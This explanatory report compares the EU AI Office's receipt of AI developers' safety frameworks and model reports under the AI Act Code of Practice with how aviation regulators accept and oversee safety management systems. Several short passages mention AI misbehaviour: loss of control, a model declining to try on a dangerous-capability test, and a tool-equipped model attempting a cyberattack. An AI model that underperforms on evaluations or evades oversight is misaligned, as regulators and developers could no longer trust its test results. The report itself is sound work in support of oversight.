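# EU AI Office review of AI developers' safety frameworks compared with aviation oversight of safety management systems

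## The two oversight systems in outline

Airlines and the developers of the most capable AI models on the European market must each design a system for finding and controlling the safety risks of their work, put it in writing, and answer for it to a public authority. Aviation regulators call this a safety management system (SMS) and have been checking such systems for more than ten years. AI developers have had comparable duties under the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2025. Most meet them by sending a Safety and Security Framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Office has had the power to enforce those duties only since 2 August 2026.

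### What a safety management system is

For most of the history of flight, safety improved when investigators worked out why an aircraft had crashed and regulators changed the rules to prevent similar accidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, described that approach as reactive in its rule *Safety Management Systems* (2024). A safety management system (SMS) is supposed to let a company find hazards before anyone is hurt.

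The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, divides a safety management system (SMS) into four components: safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion. ICAO's current text, in *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025), lists twelve elements under these components. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses the same four components.

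Under safety policy, managers commit themselves to objectives, give people defined responsibilities and provide the money. A single accountable executive answers for the whole system and cannot delegate that accountability. The company must also specify which levels of management may decide that a risk is tolerable. In its guidance for inspectors, *Safety Management System* (2026), the FAA wants measurable objectives and considers targets such as zero accidents to be of limited value. A carrier can meet such a target for years while its safety margins shrink.

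Safety risk management is design work in which staff study an operation, look for hazards, judge how likely and severe the consequences would be, and put controls in place. Safety assurance is the checking that follows, using audits, investigations and employees' reports. Safety promotion covers training and communication, so that people understand the procedures and know how to report a problem.

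Suppose an airline's flight data show that crews are often too high and too fast on the approach to one mountain airport. In risk management, the airline starts from this hazard, which could lead to an aircraft running off the runway, and designs a control, such as a simulator session for every pilot before a first flight there. Promotion consists of the training itself and the notice explaining the reason for it. Policy sets who may accept the remaining risk. Some months later, as part of assurance, the airline checks the flight data again. If the approaches are no better, the FAA's guidance distinguishes two explanations. Pilots may have been flying there without the session, in which case the airline corrects the lapse. If they all attended, the control does not work, and the airline has to return to risk management and design another.

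Much of the value of an SMS comes from telling those two cases apart, which is hard for an outsider to observe because the airline's safety manual would look the same in both.

An SMS also supplements ordinary safety law. The FAA tells its inspectors that an operator may not use its SMS, or its own decision to accept a risk, as a substitute for complying with another regulation. An airline with a poor SMS still has to fly certified aircraft with licensed pilots.

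### Who regulates aviation safety

ICAO's council adopts standards as annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944, and its 193 member states write them into their own law. ICAO does not certify or inspect airlines. A state that does not comply with a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, so the standards bind only conditionally. Annex 19, which covers safety management, dates from 2013, and its second amendment became applicable on 26 November 2026.

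Under Annex 19, states must require an SMS from airlines that fly internationally, the companies that maintain those airlines' aircraft, aircraft and engine manufacturers, air traffic services and certified airports. The new amendment adds certified heliports and operators of remotely piloted aircraft on international flights. An airline's SMS must be acceptable to the state where the airline has its principal place of business, and that state must periodically reassess it. ICAO has audited states since 1999, according to *Safety Management*, an overview of its work. It also expects each state to run a State Safety Programme, an integrated set of laws and activities for managing aviation safety nationally.

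In the United States, the FAA both writes the rules and oversees the airlines. A 2015 rule required scheduled airlines to have an SMS, and a 2024 rule extended the requirement to commuter and charter operators, commercial air tours and certain manufacturers. To justify the extension, the FAA reviewed accidents from 2015 to 2019. Commuter and charter operators had 215 accidents, with 121 deaths, and air tours had 33, with 16 deaths. Judging in hindsight, the agency concluded that an SMS could have mitigated 39 of the accidents that killed or seriously injured people. It did not compare operators with and without an SMS, and it quantified the rule's costs but not its benefits.

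The EU splits aviation oversight between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and national aviation authorities. EASA drafts common rules, certifies aircraft designs and inspects the national authorities, which certify and oversee most airlines. The AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose AI models directly, without a comparable national layer.

### The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models

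General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and AI agents, can perform many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, the AI Office's rule of thumb is that a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

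The Act's most demanding duties apply to a smaller class, general-purpose models "with systemic risk". *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, an annotated copy of Article 55 from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, includes the legal definition. A systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of these models and can spread at scale through the products built on them. It has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

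The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The number of companies this covers is uncertain. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

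Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, meaning every company that develops one and places it on the EU market. Providers must draw up technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
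- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- to track and report serious incidents;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion.

Providers must also notify the European Commission that they have such a model. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists this duty first.

All of this began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office had no power to enforce it until 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while later models get no grace period. The older models include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the code's drafters gave in July 2025 as examples of the top class.

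### The Code of Practice and its two documents

Article 55 gives providers very little detail on what an adequate risk assessment involves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, supplies that detail. Of its three chapters (transparency, copyright, and safety and security), only the last deals with systemic risk.

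The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. However, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Code's objectives, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. A company that does not adhere to the Code must still meet all its duties under the Act. Unless it complies with a harmonised European standard, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance under *Article 55*.

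Companies that sign the Code mostly gain predictability. The European Commission promised in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) that, for signatories, it would focus its enforcement on monitoring adherence to the Code. Signing is optional, but the Code becomes in practice the standard that the AI Office checks signatories against.

The safety chapter centres on two documents. The first is the Safety and Security Framework, which covers the whole company and describes how the signatory assesses and reduces systemic risk. The signatory must define tiers of risk, justify its criteria for judging a risk acceptable, and outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It must also explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to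 proceed, who inside the company is responsible for what, and how it will update the document.

The signatory must complete the procedure underlying its Framework at least once before it places a model on the market. Staff identify the systemic risks, analyse each one, and decide whether the risks are acceptable by the company's own criteria. If they are not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the procedure. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it has set in advance, such as after a given amount of training. It also keeps monitoring the model after release.

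The second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, usually concerns a single model. The signatory must prepare it before placing the model on the market and keep it up to date. It describes the model, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in place, and gives the company's reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. One report may cover several models if the company's work on one can't be understood without its work on the others. Smaller companies may give less detail. Signatories send the reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only "as necessary".

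Most of this resembles aviation safety management. The loop of identifying, analysing and mitigating risks is risk management, and the trigger-point tests and post-release monitoring serve as assurance. The counterpart to safety promotion is more limited, a commitment to a "healthy risk culture". The overlap is closest on responsibilities, which the Code divides into four kinds: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of how to interpret these provisions, connects them to best practice in other safety-critical industries.

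The two systems are less alike in the regulations that underlie them. Under Annex 19, a company builds its SMS on compliance with existing safety regulations, of which aviation has many. The AI Act has no equivalent of airframe certification or pilot licensing for frontier models. If a developer's Framework is poor, far fewer other requirements can make up for it, so the quality of the regulator's check probably matters more than it does for an airline.

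### Who has signed

In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories of the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Many of the 21 probably have no model with systemic risk and so have no obligations under the safety chapter for now.

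The list of signatories has shrunk slightly. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 names at the start, and a previous version of the European Commission's page listed 28 plus xAI. Since then, one company has joined the list and eight have left it, none of them a leading model developer. The important absences predate these changes. Meta announced before the first list came out that it would not sign, although the European Commission records that Meta later joined a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. The large Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, are not on the list either.

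At the end of July 2026, OpenAI described how its safety practices align with the Code (Daws, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, 2026). A regulator has to start from such accounts because the company knows its own operation best. But when the FAA certifies a new airline, it evaluates both the design of the airline's SMS and its performance, and a company's documents are much better evidence of design than of performance. They can show that a developer has defined its risk tiers and named the people responsible. They are weaker evidence that those people would hold back a profitable model if it tested badly. A regulator therefore has to do more than read what it receives to know that a company's safety system works.

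## Acceptance of a safety management system and receipt of a safety framework

When a company submits a description of its safety system, the regulator can assess the system and record that it meets the rules, which aviation authorities call acceptance. It can also log the documents and assess the system later. Aviation authorities do both, depending on the kind of company and whether it is already operating. Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office receives documents but does not make an acceptance decision.

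### ICAO's standard

Under Annex 19, as ICAO amended it in 2025, an airline's SMS "shall be made acceptable" to its home state. Annex 19 uses the same phrase for the other organisations that must have an SMS and names the relevant state in each case. A manufacturer's SMS, for example, must be acceptable to the state with jurisdiction over its design or final assembly work.

ICAO does not define "acceptable" in the annex or prescribe a procedure for deciding whether an SMS is acceptable. States must ensure that each company has a plan for putting its SMS in place, but they may assess the finished system before issuing a certificate or over several years of inspections. The wording still implies that someone in the authority eventually judges whether the system is acceptable.

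### The EU's check before certification

In the EU, an airline must pass this check before it may operate. Two provisions of the air operations regulation set this requirement, one addressed to the airline and the other to the authority.

ORO.GEN.200 requires the airline to have clear lines of responsibility under an accountable manager, a safety policy, a process for finding hazards and managing the risks, trained staff, written descriptions of its main processes, and a function that monitors whether the airline is following the rules. EU law calls this the "management system" and treats safety management as part of it.

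Under ARO.GEN.310, the authority must verify that an applicant complies with the requirements, and it issues the certificate once it is satisfied. EASA's guidance on the provision is that the authority should assess the management system, review the operations manual, audit the company at its premises and require at least one demonstration flight. If the authority finds a gap, the applicant must close it before the authority issues the certificate. If the authority does not respond, the applicant has no certificate and can't carry paying passengers.

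The authority does not issue a separate letter accepting the SMS, because the certificate covers the whole organisation. Auditors can confirm that a new airline has a hazard-reporting system and ask staff how they would use it, but they can't yet see whether pilots report their own mistakes, because the airline has hardly any operating history.

### The FAA's acceptance of large airlines' systems

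The American scheduled airlines covered by the 2015 rule were already flying, so the FAA could not make the SMS a condition of entry for them. Instead, it used two decisions spread over three years. *Safety Management Systems (SMS)* (2015), an FAA notice to inspectors, sets out the procedure.

Each airline had to submit an implementation plan by 9 September 2015. For every requirement of Part 5, the FAA's regulation on safety management, the airline either cited a document showing that it already complied or described what it would do, who would do it and by when. The FAA inspectors assigned to the airline checked that the plan was complete and realistic. A specialist office at FAA headquarters then reviewed it, checking whether the airline had named a suitable accountable executive and set aside enough people for the work. The FAA had to approve the plan by 9 March 2016, and it told inspectors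 to treat the lack of an acceptable plan by then like any other breach of the regulations.

Acceptance of the SMS itself came afterwards. As the airline built each part, the inspectors evaluated the relevant processes, such as flight operations, maintenance and cabin services, against Part 5. The whole SMS had to be in place by 9 March 2018. The airline kept flying under the inspectors' ordinary oversight throughout, even if the review was slow.

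The FAA warned that a plan that scheduled every component for evaluation in the month before the deadline would place unrealistic expectations on its inspectors. It also told inspectors to be careful about approving revisions that moved all the completion dates to the end of the three years, because approving a revised plan implied that the agency had enough staff available to do the evaluations on time.

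### The declaration of compliance

The FAA chose a much lighter procedure for the charter, commuter and air tour operators that the 2024 rule brought in. Existing operators must have an SMS and send the agency a declaration of compliance by 28 May 2027.

The declaration is a short legal document. Under the FAA's guidance to inspectors, *SMS Implementation for 14 CFR Parts 121 and 135 Certificate Holders* (12 June 2026), it must give the operator's name, certificate number and address, state that the operator has developed and implemented an SMS that meets Part 5, and be signed by the accountable executive or another senior manager. The *SMS Workshop Resource Packet* (2026) from Vertical Aviation International, a helicopter industry association, includes a sample declaration with blanks for the operator's name.

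When a declaration arrives, the inspector acknowledges it, ticks a box in the FAA's oversight database, enters the accountable executive's name and files the document permanently. The FAA tells inspectors that the acknowledgement "does not constitute FAA approval or acceptance" of the SMS. The operator does not have to send its safety manual, and if it sends one, the inspector need not evaluate the system's design at that point. Approving a manual that contains SMS procedures does not mean the FAA has accepted the SMS. Inspectors examine the system later, during routine surveillance.

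The declaration is open only to operators that the FAA had already let into the market after checking their aircraft, crews and procedures under other rules. An applicant for a charter certificate must instead answer questions about the design of all four SMS components, and the FAA then assesses how the components perform before it issues the certificate. A version of this process applies even to a company consisting of one pilot.

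Some operators wanted more contact with the regulator. In its comment on the proposed rule, LifeFlight of Maine objected that operators would have no chance to consult the FAA before it began overseeing their systems, and might fall out of compliance as a result. It proposed phasing in the requirement. Commenters who favoured this approach said it would also give inspectors time to learn about safety management. The FAA declined to phase in the requirement, but it extended the deadline from 24 months to 36 and said operators could still contact it for help.

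This procedure only loosely matches ICAO's wording. Annex 19 covers charter companies that fly internationally, but when the FAA has only acknowledged an operator's declaration, no official has yet found the operator's SMS acceptable. The FAA could reply that it will eventually judge the SMS through surveillance. That reading is defensible because the standard sets no deadline, but it allows the judgement to come well after the operator has started relying on the system.

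### What Part 5 now requires of large airlines

The 2024 rule also required the large airlines to add a code of ethics, a confidential reporting system for employees, and procedures for notifying other companies of hazards and investigating hazards that others reported to them. The FAA originally proposed that airlines submit these revisions for acceptance within 12 months, but dropped this requirement from the final rule. The FAA considered a separate submission unnecessary because airlines already had to provide, on request, information showing that their SMS met the regulation, and its inspectors could check the changes with their existing methods.

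In the version of Part 5 in force in August 2026, acceptance is mostly a past requirement. An airline that had "an SMS acceptable to the FAA" by 28 May 2024 had to revise it by 28 May 2025, and must maintain the system for as long as the airline is authorised to fly. The FAA does not require the airline to submit the revised system for acceptance or to file a declaration, but the airline must still produce evidence on request. New applicants still face an evaluation during certification.

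Manufacturers follow a different route. Those already in production had to submit an implementation plan for FAA approval by 28 November 2024 and must have the SMS running by 28 May 2027. A manufacturer applying for a new production certificate only has to submit the plan to meet the SMS requirements for getting the certificate. It has 36 months from submission to implement the system.

The FAA has therefore moved away from formally accepting a company's whole safety management system, except for companies seeking to enter the market. It could do this with the large airlines because it had already accepted their original systems and had inspectors who knew the companies.

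### What a signatory sends to the AI Office

Under Measure 1.1 of the Code, a signatory must have "confirmed" its Framework before release. The Code's glossary, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines a confirmed document as one that has received the approvals required by the company's own governance procedures. The company decides who gives those approvals, though readers from aviation may mistake confirmation for a regulator's decision.

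Under Measure 1.1, the company must confirm the Framework internally no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and no later than two weeks before placing the model on the market. Under Measure 1.4, it then has five business days to give the AI Office access to the unredacted text. The Framework may be fairly general, since the Code calls for a "high-level description" of the company's processes, including some that it has only planned.

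The Model Report contains most of the evidence. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 specify its contents:

- **Description (7.1).** The company describes the model's design, training, capabilities and tendencies, the versions it will release, and how it expects people to use them. It also supplies the model's specification, meaning the principles the company wants it to follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse, and its standing instructions.
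- **Reasons for release (7.2).** The company justifies in detail its view that the risks are acceptable, including the safety margin it has allowed. It must say under what foreseeable conditions the justification would fail, and explain how it made the decision.
- **Evidence (7.3).** The company gives all the test results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It compares the risks with safeguards in place against those of a model whose full capabilities testers have tried to draw out. It also describes the limitations of its safeguards and outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.
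- **Outside reports (7.4).** The company includes any available reports from independent evaluators and security reviewers, subject to confidentiality. If no outsider evaluated the model, it must justify that.
- **Wider changes (7.5).** The company tells the Office about anything in the model that alters the general risk picture, such as a much more efficient architecture or reasoning that humans find harder to read.

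Measure 7.6 covers updates. Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market, and may redact only what national security law requires it to withhold.

This is far more than the FAA gets with a declaration, and parts of it would let a competent reader challenge the company's conclusions. For example, the Office can learn little from a score on a test for dangerous biological knowledge if the model misunderstood the questions or declined to try, and a reader may be able to spot either problem in the randomly sampled transcripts. Five samples are too few to establish how often these problems occurred, but the Office can ask for more, and the company has agreed to provide them.

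### A release on 1 March 2027

Suppose a developer that has never had a Framework plans to release its first model with systemic risk on Monday 1 March 2027. The latest dates that the Code permits, assuming no public holidays intervene, are these:

| Date | What the company must have done |
|---|---|
| 15 February | Confirmed its Framework internally |
| 22 February | Given the AI Office access to the Framework, if it confirmed it on 15 February |
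| 1 March | Given the Office access to the full Model Report, unless the delay applies |
| 22 March | Given the Office access to the full Model Report, if the delay applies |

A company may delay its full report by up to 15 business days only if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith and it promptly files an interim report. The interim report must contain the reasons for release and the wider changes, but need not contain the test results, the samples, the account of the safeguards or the outside evaluations. The public could therefore be using a model for up to three weeks while the Office has the company's argument that it is safe but little of the evidence. The delay applies only to reporting, so the company must still finish its full risk assessment before release.

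On this schedule, the Office has the Framework for one week before the release and may first see the full Model Report on release day. The Framework could well arrive sooner, because Article 52 of the AI Act requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The company must confirm its Framework within four weeks of that notice, so a notice before 18 January would move the deadline to before 15 February. For instance, a developer that notified the Commission on 15 December 2026 would have to confirm its Framework by 12 January and give the Office access by 19 January, almost six weeks before release. The Code has no similar rule that would bring the Model Report forward. For later models the company already has a Framework, so only the Model Report is necessarily new.

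### What silence from the Office means

Neither the AI Act nor the Code obliges the AI Office to reply. A signatory that has met its deadlines and hears nothing may release the model. The company itself decides that the risks are acceptable. Under the submission rules, the Office's opinion of a company changes the timetable only through the good-faith test for late reports, which concerns lateness rather than safety.

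The Office's silence does not amount to approval either. EU law generally treats an institution's failure to respond as a decision only where legislation provides for it, and the AI Act has no such provision for Frameworks or Model Reports. If the Office concluded in June 2027 that the March release had rested on a poor risk assessment, the company could not defend itself by arguing that the Office's silence had been acceptance. The Commission could still demand information, require changes or impose a fine.

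A company outside the Code does not have to produce a Framework or a Model Report as such, but it must submit its alternative means of compliance to the Commission for assessment. In its guidelines of July 2025, the Commission suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with those in the Code. It adds that such a company may receive more requests for information, because the Office will know less about how the company complies. The law comes closer to describing an assessment by the regulator for these companies than for signatories, but it sets no date for the assessment and does not make them wait for the result before releasing a model.

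The AI Office's role is closer to that of an FAA inspector receiving a declaration of compliance than to that of a European aviation authority reviewing an application for a certificate. The company decides that it complies, tells the regulator and continues operating. The regulator records the declaration and may examine it later.

The AI Office receives much better documents than the declarations the FAA accepts. But the FAA accepts a declaration only from operators it has already certified, and it would not let a new airline begin flying on the basis of one. An AI developer, by contrast, can put its first frontier model on the European market without any regulator having examined the company.

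### The debate over prior acceptance

The AI Office could be required to formally accept a Framework or a Model Report as adequate before a model is released. The argument for this is strongest where a release can't be undone. Some developers publish their models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, for anyone to download. If the Office found a serious flaw a month later, it could order the company to withdraw the model, but it could not retrieve the downloaded copies. By contrast, a regulator can ground an airline with a bad SMS, which ends the danger from its flights.

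If a duty to decide required officials to sign a finding with reasons, they would also have to read each report and settle what they think "adequate" means. At present, the public may be unable to tell whether the Office has studied a report closely or never opened it. Companies might benefit from the change too. LifeFlight of Maine complained that operators would learn what the regulator expected only after they had built their systems, and an AI developer writing its first Framework is in much the same situation.

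The usual objection is delay, and the FAA's experience suggests it is serious. The agency gave itself six months to approve the airlines' plans, and the airlines then had another two years to complete their systems. Under the Code, signatories must generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, because so much can change in that time. A review as slow as the FAA's could take longer than a model stays at the frontier. Commercial timing was evidently a concern in drafting the Code, which describes the 15-day delay as a way "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model". Deadlines for the Office would limit the harm, but officials with too many reports and too little time might simply approve them. A hurried approval could be worse than none because outsiders would trust it.

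If the Code's drafters were right about how few providers the systemic-risk duties would cover, the Office would have at most about 15 Frameworks to examine, which a properly staffed regulator could manage. Model Reports are more numerous and more urgent. If hundreds of models cross the computing threshold, as the drafters warned, a review before every release would look much less practical.

A regulator's acceptance of a safety system also lets the company deflect blame after an accident, and gives officials a reason to defend their decision when they should be reconsidering it. ICAO tries to prevent this with a note in Annex 19 that none of its provisions is intended to transfer a company's responsibilities to the state. The FAA's repeated reminders that acknowledgement is not acceptance may partly reflect the same concern, although its guidance does not explain them. Such statements can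 preserve a company's legal duties but probably do less to protect a regulator's reputation. Declining to make a formal decision doesn't offer much protection either. If a model caused a disaster and the AI Office had held the relevant test results for two months, few people would excuse the Office because it had never formally accepted them.

In 2024 the FAA considered an acceptance step for the large airlines' revisions to their safety management systems and concluded that it added nothing. Opponents of an acceptance step could also cite this conclusion, but it is weak evidence about what a new regulator should do. The FAA's reasoning depended on inspectors who already knew each airline, tested methods for checking it, and an original system that the agency had accepted years before. The AI Office has no comparable history with the developers. The procedure the FAA used in 2015, when safety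 management was new to most of the airlines and to many of its inspectors, seems a better guide.

A version of that procedure would avoid the worst delays. The Office could examine each company's Framework against a published set of questions and issue a reasoned finding within a fixed period, while the company continued to release models under its existing duties. A negative finding would start a timetable for corrections. The Office could probably give this kind of non-binding opinion under its present powers, but making release conditional on a favourable opinion would almost certainly require amending the AI Act. This would do little about a dangerous model released during the review. The case for requiring a decision before release is considerably stronger when the release can't be reversed.

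## Approval of changes and updates to models and frameworks

A regulator's judgement of a company goes out of date when the company changes, for example when an airline adds aircraft or replaces managers, or when an AI developer retrains a model or rewrites its Framework. In Europe, an aviation authority must approve an airline's more important changes before they take effect, and the airline notifies it of the others. Signatories assess their own changes and send the results to the AI Office, which has no approval role.

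### How EU rules sort an airline's changes

ORO.GEN.130, part of the EU's *Organisation Requirements for Air Operations [Part-ORO]*, determines which changes an airline must have approved in advance. These are changes that affect the scope of its certificate, its operations specifications or either of two parts of its management system. The operations specifications, which are attached to the certificate, list what the airline may do. The form in EASA's *Draft Annex to draft Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/…* has entries for the aircraft model, the area of operation and special permissions, such as landing in low visibility or carrying dangerous goods.

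Under ORO.GEN.130, an airline needs prior approval to change two parts of its management system: the lines of responsibility and accountability, including the accountable manager's own accountability for safety, and the safety policy. An airline that wants its safety manager to report to a different executive therefore needs approval first. ORO.GEN.130 does not mention the process for finding hazards and managing risks, so an airline can probably change how it scores a risk without approval. The boundary is a little unclear, because EASA's guidance on these rules, *AMC/GM to Annex III (Part-ORO)*, includes "safety policy and procedures" among its typical examples of changes that may need approval, and a cautious authority could read "procedures" broadly.

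The airline can make all other changes without prior approval, under a procedure that sets out how it will manage them and notify the authority. The airline proposes this procedure when it applies for its certificate, and the authority approves it. The procedure can't remove any change from the group that needs prior approval, and the airline needs approval to alter the procedure, so it can't gradually widen its own discretion.

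Authorities still have to review notified changes. *ARO.GEN.330 Changes*, the UK version of a rule inherited from the EU, requires the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) to assess each notification and request further changes if the airline's plan breaches the rules. If an airline makes a change without the required approval, the CAA must suspend, limit or revoke its certificate.

The FAA also uses operations specifications to control what an airline may do. Under Part 119 of the agency's regulations, an airline normally applies for an amendment at least 15 days before the change, or 90 days before larger changes such as a merger. The FAA can also initiate an amendment, giving the airline at least seven days to comment. The amendment normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days after the airline receives notice of it, although the agency can act immediately in an emergency.

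### One change from application to approval

Suppose a European airline wants to start carrying dangerous goods, such as industrial chemicals and lithium batteries, on 1 June. It has the aircraft and the crews, but its operations specifications do not permit this cargo.

The airline's staff first use its SMS to identify hazards, such as a leaking container or a battery fire in the hold, and write procedures for checking, separating and loading the cargo. They revise the operations manual and draw up a training programme, which also needs the authority's approval. EASA advises airlines to apply at least 30 days ahead, so the airline sends its application and these documents by 2 May.

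The authority then audits the airline. According to the guidance collected in *Regulation (EU) 965/2012 on air operations* (2020), an unofficial consolidation, it should limit the audit to the change. An inspector might interview the loading staff and watch them check a shipment, but would have no reason to re-examine how the airline trains its pilots. If the inspector finds that the night shift has not had the new training, the authority withholds approval until those staff have been trained.

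Once satisfied, the authority approves the change in writing and reissues the operations specifications with the entry for dangerous goods marked "yes". The airline must give 30 days' notice, but the authority does not have to answer within that time, so if it has not answered by 1 June, the airline has to wait.

In the same month, the airline redesigns the form on which employees report hazards. It follows its procedure for minor changes, sends the authority the amended page and starts using the form without waiting for an answer. The authority should acknowledge the amendment within 10 working days.

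### What the Code requires when something changes

Measure 1.3 of the Code requires signatories to keep their Framework up to date and "at least state-of-the-art". Each update must include a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the Framework changed.

The company must also assess its Framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework has become inadequate or that it is not following the Framework. These grounds could include a serious incident, a new way of developing models, or a safeguard that is becoming less effective.

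The assessment covers whether the Framework suits the company's models, including those it expects to have over the next 12 months, and whether the company has followed it. Staff must record any departures from the Framework, with the reasons, and plan how to correct any that might recur. That record would be very useful to a regulator, but Measure 1.4 only requires the company to send the AI Office the Framework and its updates, so the Office would have to ask for the assessment.

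Measure 7.6 deals with the Model Report. A signatory must update it when there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the company's case that the risks are acceptable. The text reproduced by the Future of Life Institute gives five examples:

- one of the conditions under which the company said its case would fail has occurred;
- the model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially, for instance through more training, new tools or more computing power for each answer;
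- people are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways;
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new research suggests that the original tests were unreliable, or provides much better ones.

The company usually has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update. But if it changes the model deliberately, it must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before making the changed model available.

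The most capable models also need an updated report at least every six months. A company may skip this update if the model has not changed since the last report, if a more capable model will replace it on the market within a month, or if it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a model already assessed.

An AI developer must do its safety work before a deliberate change reaches the public, much as an airline must. The airline must then wait for the regulator's decision, but the developer can release the model immediately. The developer must send the Office the updated report within five business days of confirming it internally.

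If a company confirms its update and releases the changed model on Monday 7 June 2027, the Office may not see the report until 14 June. The company can delay a report on a change by up to 15 business days, on the same terms as a first report. On the natural reading of Measure 7.7, this would move the deadline to 5 July, four weeks after the release. A company that confirms its update well before the release must send the report earlier, but the Code does not require it to confirm early.

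The deadline for a change is thus more lenient than for a new model, whose full report is normally due by release day. This matters because the Commission defines a model broadly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, quotes the Commission's guidelines in its template for companies, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Under these guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run, the main and most expensive stage of training, and anything the provider later develops from that run belongs to the same model. If a company spent months improving a released model and sold the result under a new name, the result would probably still count under the Code as a change to an existing model.

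### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

Companies release many models that are smaller or cheaper variants of one they have already assessed. Appendix 2 of the Code lets them do less work on these models if they can show, for a given systemic risk, that the new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model".

The company must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the company developed it. The model must also have been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the Office must have received its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without the assessment or the report. In all cases, the company must have no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

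The comparison has three parts. First, the company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. Second, the new model must score no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general ability and of skills relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the company must know of no difference in the models' capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The company must allow a safety margin for errors in its measurements and explain its reasoning in the Model Report.

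A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation for that risk, and the company does not have to give outside researchers free access to study the risk after release. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, it is also exempt from the six-monthly updates.

Relying on a reference model's assessment is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive tests on a weaker model. But the Office only needs to have received the reference model's report, so if the assessment was poor and nobody at the Office noticed, the company can rely on it for several later models. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped, and the Code does not expressly require it to withdraw the dependent models in the meantime.

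### Three changes under the Code

Post-training is the stage after pre-training in which a company shapes a model's behaviour and improves particular skills. Suppose a company trains a released model further on long programming tasks, and the model also becomes much better at finding security flaws. This is a deliberate and material change, so the company must complete a full assessment before releasing the updated model. The exemption would not cover the cyber risk, because the model's scores have risen.

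If extra training only makes the model's answers shorter, the company may reasonably conclude that its safety case still holds and release the change without updating the report. The company has to test the model to know whether the training had any other effect. METR's template includes lighter tests after every post-training phase, and the results would show whether a full assessment was necessary.

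Now suppose the company leaves the model unchanged but lets it operate a web browser and run programs on other computers. Measure 7.6 lists additional tools as a possible trigger, and this one could easily be material. The model might now attempt a cyberattack, when previously it could only describe one. Similarly, the airline in the earlier example kept the same aircraft but wanted to use them for something riskier.

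If the browser makes a new kind of attack possible, the model should fail the other parts of the comparison, even though benchmarks run without the browser would give the same scores as before. A company might be tempted to claim the exemption based on those scores. If a customer connects the model to such a tool, the provider has not deliberately changed anything. The provider must still update its report if the new use undermines its safety case, but it has a reasonable time to do so after finding out.

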